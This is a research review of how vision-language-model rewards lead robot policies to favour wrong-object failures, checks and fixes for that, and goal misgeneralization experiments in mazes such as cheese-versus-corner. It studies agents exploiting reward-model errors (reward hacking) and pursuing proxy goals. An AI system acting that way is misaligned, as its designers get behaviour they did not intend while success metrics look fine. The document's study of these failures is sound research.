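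A designer would notice a collapse like that. Milder optimization doesn't prevent the problem, and makes it harder to detect because success is still rising. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, 2.0 after half and 3.8 by the end.

### Predicting the effect in a stacking task

The growth rule uses only the starting policy's episodes, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. In their second task, the robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Stacking the decoy is a wrong-object failure.

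The starting policy mostly picks a cube by its position, so a wrong stack replaces a correct one rather than an episode in which nothing happens. The rule then has to compare wrong stacks with correct stacks. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, as Luo and colleagues number them. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, position affected the scores more than any difference between the cubes.

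CriticHack therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if the near-red decoy was in the second position. In that placement, Robometer's mean score was 0.67 for wrong stacks and 0.55 for correct ones, and training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent. With the cubes swapped, training removed wrong stacks entirely, as predicted. They also disappeared in a third set-up with the target in the first position and both near-red and blue decoys. Training on the hand-written success signal removed wrong stacks in the placement where training on Robometer increased them.

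These results strongly support the explanation, but they also show that applying it takes some understanding of the policy. In the swapped placement, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, above the 0.34 average for all episodes, so the drawer version of the rule would have wrongly predicted growth. The correct comparison was with correct stacks, which averaged 0.73.

### A check before training

A designer can use this rule to check a reward model before training. The designer runs the starting policy once, labels each episode by outcome, scores the episodes with the reward model, and compares the mean score of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they compete with. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common.

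The check needed between 120 and 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were right in all nine cases where Luo and colleagues trained the full network, and they made seven of those predictions before training. Without a simulator, people can label the episodes by watching videos. On the real robot's videos, the starting policy's wrong-object failures had a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all its episodes, so the check would have given a warning there too.

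However, this check only works if the designer knows which failure to look for. Luo and colleagues defined wrong-object failures in advance and chose scenes with a tempting alternative object. If a reward model overrated a failure that nobody had thought of, those episodes would be counted with the other failures and the check would miss them. Reviewing the highest-scoring failures by eye could help, since a person might notice a kind of failure that has no label yet.

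### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues' fix changes the images that Robometer scores. After an episode ends, the software restores the simulator state for each of the eight frames. It returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the frame again. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show it closed, so opening it can't look like progress.

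On the starting policy's episodes, this re-rendered reward averaged 0.61 for successes, 0.19 for wrong-object failures and 0.27 overall. Because wrong-object failures scored below the overall average, the growth rule predicted that they would not increase. Training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as with the completion reward. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real robot, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the original Robometer policies.

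Two control experiments support the explanation. Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from the new rendering. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot usually nudges another drawer while opening the right one, so this rule withheld the reward from 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes.

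The repair needs the simulator's state, just as a hand-written reward does, but no labels or further training of the reward model. Somebody also has to specify which objects the instruction names, so the part of the intent that Robometer missed, which drawer the designer meant, again comes from code. With the same state, the designer could have measured the middle drawer directly, which worked equally well on this task. Re-rendering would be more useful for a task such as folding a cloth, where the right object is easy to specify but success is hard to measure. Luo and colleagues didn't test a task like that.

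Re-rendering also hides side effects. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer would get the same reward as one that doesn't, because the new images show the vase upright. Moving the wrong object no longer raises the reward, but it doesn't lower it either.

As another repair, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize success from 384 episodes labelled by the simulator, then used its output as the reward for the second starting policy. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave practically the same result as using the classifier alone. They also tried a simpler repair, subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, but this ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

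### How far the results extend

Luo and colleagues trained full networks on only two simulated tasks, and tested only the drawer task on a real robot. Each policy was specialized for one task and started with a low success rate. A general-purpose robot policy might respond differently, and training would have fewer mistakes to amplify in a policy that rarely touched the wrong object. The partly open upper drawer may also have made that mistake unusually easy to make.

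In the simpler experiment with 24 noise sequences, wrong-object failures clearly rose in only 11 of 20 training runs. They rose in every drawer run that used Robometer, but in none of the six that used LIV, the contrastive model from the PrefVLM experiments. But LIV also hardly improved success on the drawer task, so it isn't a safer choice.

### False positives in other tasks

A high score for a wrong-object failure is a false positive, a reward for behaviour that didn't follow the instruction. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) examines false positives in three games where the normal reward is rare: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game; Minigrid, a grid of rooms and objects; and Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The agents received step-by-step instructions and an extra reward when a VLM judged that they had followed one. The VLMs had been further trained on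 expert play from each game.

The scores in the table aren't comparable between games. Pixl2R scores the current image, while ELLM- scores the change over the agent's recent trajectory.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Bonus for novel observations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
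| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |

Agents trained with VLM rewards did worse than agents given no extra reward, and much worse than agents given a bonus for seeing something new, which doesn't use instructions. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received VLM rewards for falling off cliffs.

To separate the effects of missed rewards and false positives, the study replaced the VLM with artificial rewards containing controlled errors. One version left out a percentage of the correct rewards. The other gave every correct reward but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of map locations. The false positives lowered the final score more, but that version also contained more errors, because a map has many more locations than instructions to complete. The experiment shows that small, scattered false positives can lower the score substantially, but it doesn't establish that one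 false positive is worse than one missed reward.

The growth rule suggests why missed rewards might often be less harmful than false positives. Suppose Robometer had missed half of the successes in the drawer task and scored them at 0.18. The mean score for successes would fall from 0.64 to 0.41, but the average over all episodes would also fall, to 0.28. Successes would still score above average, so they would still grow, but more slowly. A false positive, however, can cause a failure to grow when it would otherwise have shrunk.

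BiMI, the study's remedy, gives a reward once, when the similarity to the instruction passes a high threshold, and gives smaller rewards for instructions that the VLM often reports as complete. It tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid but lowered it in Crafter. According to the study, its results may exaggerate the harm from false positives because its tasks had extremely rare rewards. Agents in such tasks receive few correct rewards to counteract the wrong ones.

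The nut-assembly agent in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (June 2026) failed more obviously than the agent in the drawer task. It collected mistaken rewards without ever finishing its task, because the VLM tended to report success as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. A designer who also tracked real success would have noticed this failure, but not the one in the drawer task, where real success was rising.

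The paper's method, Demo2Reward, uses a few demonstrations to improve the instruction given to the VLM. It cuts each demonstration into clips that end at different points, and a person labels which ones show a completed task. A second VLM then proposes new wordings, and the software keeps a new wording if it improves

score = share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

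The small factor makes avoiding false positives the priority. On a can-moving task, the original instruction produced false positives on 26.1 percent of unfinished clips and recognized every finished one, for a score of 0.749. The best new instruction produced no false positives but recognized only 68.8 percent of finished clips, for a score of 1.007. A prompt that always led to the answer "no" would score almost as high, at 1.000, so the method repeats the search from several starting points to avoid settling on such a prompt.

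Policies trained with the new instructions did better on most tasks. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate was about 20 points higher than with the original instruction and similar to the rate with a hand-written success check. Some of the new instructions described the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM identified the stick as red when it was next to the gripper. The wording had been tuned to a particular model, which made it a worse description of the task for a human reader.

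Demo2Reward probably wouldn't have fixed the drawer problem. Its negative examples are unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, in which the robot is already working on the right object. An instruction could lead to correct scores on all of these examples and still produce a high score for the wrong drawer. Adding a few videos of the robot opening the wrong drawer as negative examples would be an obvious extension.

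### A wrong reward or a wrong goal?

Skilfully opening the wrong drawer is a case of reward misspecification, because Robometer gave this behaviour nearly the same average score as success during training. The robot looks like an agent with the wrong goal, but its case differs from CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the agent's goal diverged from it only in new levels. Here the policies were tested on the task they had trained on, and replacing the reward removed most of the effect.

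Whether it also counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. The policy raised its reward partly by exploiting an error in Robometer, which is reward hacking in the usual sense. Under the stricter definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward must fall below that of the starting policy. The success rate rose, so this wouldn't be hacking if the true reward is the success rate alone, but it would be if the true reward also includes a large enough penalty for opening the wrong drawer.

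A policy could also learn the wrong goal in the stacking task. Training with Robometer reached 88 percent success, but the bright red cube was always in the second position, so "stack the bright red cube" and "stack the cube in the second position" earned the same reward. The starting policy already tended to choose by position. Luo and colleagues tested each trained policy only in the placement it had trained on, so a policy that ignored colour would have done just as well, whether it was trained on Robometer's reward or the hand-written success signal.

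## Maze experiments: what agents pursue when the reward was correct

In *CriticHack*'s stacking task, the red cube and the second position always went together, so even a perfect success signal could not have distinguished them. Two rewards that give the same values on every training trajectory produce the same updates to the agent's network, whether they come from code, a person or a VLM. A better reward can therefore change the agent's goal only if it gives different values on some of those trajectories.

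### The identical-updates argument

Suppose a designer trains two copies of an agent with the same starting weights, levels and random numbers, but one copy gets its reward from code and the other from a VLM. The copies start with the same policy, so their first episodes are identical. If the two rewards agree on those episodes, the algorithm updates both networks in the same way, and the next episodes are identical too. If the rewards agree throughout training, the networks finish with the same weights and will behave the same way in any new situation, including one in which the rewards would have disagreed. With different random numbers, single runs would differ, but each outcome would be as likely under one reward as under the other.

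The argument works because the algorithm receives only numbers, not the sentence or code that produced them. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the related point that reward changes the agent's network during training, and the trained agent doesn't in general seek reward. Some algorithms are proven to find an optimal policy for a given reward. Value iteration, the essay's example, keeps an estimate of the value of every state and repeatedly passes rewards back to neighbouring states. But a neural network trained on a sample of mazes has no such guarantee for other mazes.

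In a maze with cheese in it, one reward function gives 10 for reaching the cheese, and another gives 10 for reaching the top right corner. The two agree in training, where the cheese is always in that corner, but they can differ once the cheese is somewhere else.

| What the mouse does | Reward for cheese | Reward for corner |
|---|---|---|
| Training maze: reaches the corner and the cheese | 10 | 10 |
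| Training maze: gets lost | 0 | 0 |
| New maze: reaches cheese that is somewhere else | 10 | 0 |
| New maze: reaches the empty corner | 0 | 10 |

Only the first two rows affect training, and there the rewards are equal.

Real VLM rewards rarely match a success signal exactly. They may contain errors or give partial credit along the way. These differences change the agent's updates and may change what it learns, but not necessarily in favour of the intended goal. If the cheese is always in the corner, a reward that rises as the mouse approaches the cheese is identical to one that rises as it approaches the corner, even if the VLM recognizes cheese perfectly.

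### The cheese maze

Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment in a maze game from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels. The agent, a mouse, learned from the screen image to reach cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for such a failure. Training must be varied enough to teach general skills, and some proxy goal must correlate with the reward in training but not elsewhere. Most real tasks probably meet both conditions. The goal the agent learns then depends on what its network and learning algorithm pick up most easily. The researchers expect the agent to learn a proxy when the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended goal, or when the agent achieves the proxy more often.

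The agent can also learn the wrong goal when the two goals differ in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The agent did better in fully random mazes when the region was larger, but it continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Separating the goals therefore requires training trajectories on which the rewards differ, but a few may not be enough.

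Another of their tasks shows this more clearly. The agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. A reward for keys would have come at different times from the real one, so the two were never identical in training. The agent still learned to value keys, perhaps because keys came up more often than rewards.

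The same correct reward can produce two different proxies within one agent. The algorithm in these experiments trains a policy along with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to the end wall, whether or not the coin was there, while the policy kept going through the wall when it could.

Saying that such an agent pursues a goal requires some evidence that it isn't just behaving erratically. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable a path would be for an agent heading for some square and for a policy with no goal. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that headed for the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation clearly separates these two kinds of failure,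 but it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Inside the maze network

"Goes to the corner" also oversimplifies what some of these agents do. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the Langosco agents, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, and it reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them.

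Whether the agent went for the cheese depended on the maze. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome 82.4 percent of the time. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it.

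This makes sense given how the mouse was trained. The cheese was always somewhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right, so the mouse could earn the full reward by heading for that corner and then going for any cheese nearby. Nothing in training corrected it for ignoring cheese far from the corner.

The network did encode the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of numbers inside the network) that were active at that location. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the layer containing these channels to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

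The agent's network had information about the cheese and used it in some mazes but not others, so the agent's failure to reach the cheese doesn't mean that it couldn't detect the cheese. A reward model that recognizes cheese more accurately would address a different problem.

### Colour, shape and earlier goals

Color can be a proxy too. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the test in simpler mazes, with a fixed 5 × 5 layout and no dead ends, and got the same result. It also points out that this is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to reach the line rather than anything yellow, and the training rewards fit both goals.

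Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The reward was correct throughout. The 12 goal objects were crosses, diamonds, plusses and rings, each in black, red or blue. Twelve agents trained on one goal and another 96 trained on two goals in sequence, with 3 million steps per goal. For part of the analysis, they added agents that had trained with a distractor object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

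Brown and Young then tested every agent with two objects at a time. Some of the 24 test objects had a new colour, green, or one of two new shapes. They ran each agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object it reached first.

The agents might have behaved erratically, since their training had covered few of these pairs, if any. To find out, Brown and Young used the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a bigger lead in score means a higher chance of being chosen. They fitted a score for each object to each agent's choices on three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent, although training had done nothing to make them so.

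On average, the agents' preferences depended more on shape than on colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. Brown and Young link this to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But the Langosco agents had convolutional networks too, so the details of the network or the drawings must also matter. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions to the preference for shape, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that preferred red objects to diamonds. A designer therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will learn.

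Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied more on that feature and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

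Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed level, and features that the network learns easily rise the most. Some features also affect each other. If the fixed level is 1 and all values start at zero, their fitted figures give roughly these results:

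| Training | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

After training on the red diamond, red has a value of 0.56 and the cross shape −0.14. A red cross therefore starts the second stage at 0.42, and training needs to add only 0.58 to reach 1. Both agents end up valuing the red cross equally, so their training rewards would look the same. But if they had to choose between a red object of another shape and a cross of another colour, they would tend to choose differently.

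The model predicts choices better when it includes the whole training history. Its average error (KL divergence) was 0.15, compared with 0.20 for a version that used only the latest goal and 0.37 for a baseline that treated every outcome as equally likely. A version that included both goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order mattered little overall, though it had a clear effect when goals shared a feature.

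Brown and Young trained small agents in a toy setting, each from a single random seed. The many similar pipelines partly make up for the single seeds, because patterns that hold across dozens of agents are unlikely to be flukes. The results also highlight that the identical-updates argument assumes both agents start from the same network. Two agents can get the same correct reward in their last stage of training and still pursue different things because of what they learned earlier. Many of the robots trained with VLM rewards started from policies that had already learned by imitation, so some of their goals may come from that stage.

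### Changing the mazes instead of the reward

If the training mazes don't separate the two goals, designers can add mazes that do, and sometimes a little variety is enough. When Shah and colleagues placed CoinRun's coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied what happens when such levels are rare in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They use a policy's regret on each level, which is the difference between the best possible return on that level and the return the policy gets.

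Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret on the other 99 percent and a regret of at most 1 on the rest, so its average regret is at most 0.01. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well stop at the corner policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the proxy goal can count as near-optimal when the share of levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum.

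Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose instead minimizing regret on the worst possible mix of levels. A program called an adversary selects the training levels, searching for those where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks levels with the cheese far from the corner, and the regret rises from 0.01 to as much as 1. They prove that any policy within a small margin of the best on this measure is also within that margin on every other mix of the same levels, so it can't do badly by pursuing a proxy goal.

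In practice the adversary is imperfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it on the keys and chests task and on two cheese tasks, one with the cheese usually in the corner and one with it usually on a dish. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When levels were drawn at random, agents learned the right goal only if separating levels made up about 10 percent of the total in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 percent in the dish task. With an adversary, 1 percent was enough in the corner task, and some versions needed less. With the strongest version, agents learned the right goal on all three tasks at every nonzero share tested.

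That version had an unfair advantage because a separate program solved each maze to find the best possible return. A realistic adversary has to estimate that return, for example from the best return the agent has ever achieved on that level. These estimates worked poorly in the mazes with keys and chests. High returns are hard to reach by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates were probably too low for the adversary to select those levels. One adversary that used these estimates did worse than random sampling.

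The adversary also needs levels that separate the goals. When no training level did, the methods worked only if the adversary could create such levels by editing existing ones.

The same correct reward produced a mouse that went for the corner or one that went for the cheese, depending on the mazes used in training. But the method depends on the reward being reliable on the levels that separate these two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, and they acknowledge that real rewards may be misspecified in such unusual cases.

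### GPT-4 and the cheese maze

Nait El Barj and Sautory tried to correct the mouse's goal using GPT-4's judgements, while still training it in the original mazes. This is the closest test so far of whether a foundation-model reward can prevent goal misgeneralization. GPT-4 received each maze as a text grid, with 1 for a wall and 10 for the cheese, so it was not used as a VLM.

The mouse first trained for 50 million steps on the correct reward, with the cheese in a region of the top right corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory then paused training and showed GPT-4 some of the mouse's runs. They told GPT-4 that training had worked and asked in which settings the mouse might fail. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 identified the problem that the cheese was always in the same region.

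This is useful, but the prompt already included an instruction for GPT-4 to look for failures of generalization. The paper's sample answer lists eight possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheese, with the location of the cheese second. People who already knew about the corner problem chose which suggestion to follow.

They then created mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and recorded 158 runs by the paused mouse. They grouped these runs into 1,800 pairs, each from two mazes of the same size, and asked GPT-4 which run it preferred. GPT-4 favoured the second run in 56 percent of cases and the first in 43 percent, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

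GPT-4 was much better at judging runs than at solving mazes. It correctly determined whether a run reached the cheese in 77 of 100 examples, half of which were successes, but it solved only 10 percent of 50 mazes, all of them needing three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a promising sign that a model can supervise an agent on tasks that it can't do itself. Still, 77 percent is a modest score, since a line of code could check perfectly whether a run reached the cheese.

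A small neural network then learned a reward from GPT-4's preferences. On pairs kept out of its training, GPT-4 agreed with at least 95 percent of the network's clear preferences. But the network reproduced only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences and treated most of the others as ties.

For its last 25 million training steps, the mouse returned to the original mazes, with the learned reward replacing the correct one. A comparison mouse trained on the correct reward for all 75 million steps. Nait El Barj and Sautory repeated this for cheese regions of size 1 to 10, then tested both mice with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze.

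| Size of the cheese region in training | Test reward with GPT-4's preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 | About the same as with the correct reward |
| 2 to 7 | Higher, with the largest gain at size 4 |
| 8 | About the same |
| 9 | Higher |
| 10 | About the same |

All the mice trained on the learned reward still earned the maximum of 10 in the training mazes. Nait El Barj and Sautory show the test rewards only as a plot, averaged over the last 1.5 million steps. They don't state the number of seeds, but they mention two agents, one for each method, so each point may be a single run. The gain at size 9 but not at 8 or 10 looks like variation that more seeds would smooth out.

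The pattern fits the identical-updates argument well. With a region of size 1, every training run that reaches the corner also reaches the cheese. The learned reward may penalize going to a corner without cheese, but no such corner appears during training, so the penalty never applies. The updates weren't strictly identical, because the learned reward gives different numbers from the correct one, but the mouse could not have learned from those numbers which of the two goals was right.

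With a region of size 4, the mouse sometimes reaches the corner while the cheese is a few squares away. The correct reward gives nothing for this, while the learned reward can penalize it, and Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute the improvement to this difference. At larger sizes, the comparison mouse was already learning to go for the cheese, so there was less to correct. An equal mix of the learned and correct rewards brought no improvement below size 4. The researchers suggest that the correct reward outweighed the rare, mild penalties.

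### How much came from GPT-4?

The new reward was trained on 158 runs in the varied mazes, where the mouse itself never trained. Those runs supplied the information about cheese away from the corner, and GPT-4's preferences were only one way to extract it. The correct reward was also available, since the game always gives a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The mouse reached it within 50 steps in 46 percent of the runs, so a simple program could have labelled many of the pairs by success.

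The most informative control would be a reward learned from the program's labels instead of GPT-4's comparisons. If it worked just as well, the gain would have come from the varied mazes and not from GPT-4. Another control would have GPT-4 compare runs from the original mazes only. If that also helped, the benefit might come from having a learned reward at every step, regardless of what it had learned about cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory report neither control, so we can't tell how much each of these factors contributed.

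They also didn't compare their method with the simplest remedy, continuing to train in the varied mazes on the correct reward. They explain that their method is for cases in which a designer can't change the training environment or can't get the reward in new ones. In the cheese maze a designer can do both, but a company may be able to film a robot in a few hundred homes without being able to train it there.

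The experiment does show a way around a limit of the identical-updates argument. Two rewards may agree on every trajectory seen so far but differ on others the agent could still produce in the same mazes. A reward learned from other scenes can then favour the right trajectories, but only if the agent produces them.

### How better rewards could still help

The argument concerns rewards that agree during training, but faulty rewards often disagree with correct ones there. In *CriticHack*'s drawer task, for example, replacing Robometer's reward removed most of the rise in wrong-object failures. When an agent is rewarded for a proxy goal during training, a better reward removes a direct cause of the agent learning that goal. Much of the bad behaviour in experiments with learned rewards arises this way, so better rewards could help a lot even if they don't change what the mouse in the maze learns.

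A foundation model can also score situations for which nobody has written a reward. Adding varied mazes is easy when one line of code can detect the cheese in all of them, but a household robot would need a working reward for thousands of objects and rooms. Baumli and colleagues describe the need for so many reward functions as a main obstacle to building agents that can pursue many goals. If a VLM could supply them, training on far more varied scenes would become practical, and that variety could separate the goals.

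Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence that scoring new situations works. They used ACE, a proprietary algorithm, on CoinRun. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 new levels without reward, with the coin in random places. ACE compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at an example of each and pick the correct one, which takes one bit of information. The agent then trained on the chosen reward for another 100,000 steps in the new levels.

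| CoinRun agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, using the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person picked the reward | 71.7% |

The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, but this was a clear improvement. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. Consistent with the argument, the improvement came from further training on levels where the two candidate rewards differed. A person chose between the candidates here, but a VLM might be able to make that choice or provide the reward for the new levels directly.

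However, VLM rewards may be least reliable on levels that separate a goal from its proxy, because those levels have to contain something that is easy to mistake for success. Robometer, for instance, could barely tell the right drawer from the wrong one. Using an adversary could make this worse. It searches for levels where the agent appears to fall short, including those where the VLM wrongly withholds reward, so it could fill training with the reward model's mistakes. Nobody seems to have tried combining an adversary with VLM rewards, so how often this would happen is unknown.

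### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train agents on VLM rewards and then test them in scenes that separate the intended goal from a proxy goal. Existing tests come close. The MineCLIP agents met new weather and terrain, but the animals looked the same as in training. Roy and colleagues tested reward models on three robot tasks left out of training, using 10,000 pairs of moments per task from random and half-successful attempts. This measures whether the reward carries over to new tasks, not what an agent trained on it would pursue. They also caution that a good score doesn't necessarily mean the model can guide an agent to a goal.

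Researchers could test this with a small addition to the stacking task from *CriticHack*. They could train some policies on Robometer and others on the hand-written success signal, always with the red cube in the second position, then swap the cubes and record which one each policy stacks. The identical-updates argument gives no reason to expect the Robometer policies to choose the red cube more often. They might choose it less often, because Robometer's scores partly depended on position.

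A second version could also swap the cubes in a small share of the training episodes. Pursuing the two goals would then earn different rewards in training, if the reward model could tell which cube was red. If agents trained on a VLM reward went to the red cube as reliably as agents trained on the success signal, that would be the first direct evidence that such rewards can teach an agent the intended goal rather than its proxy.
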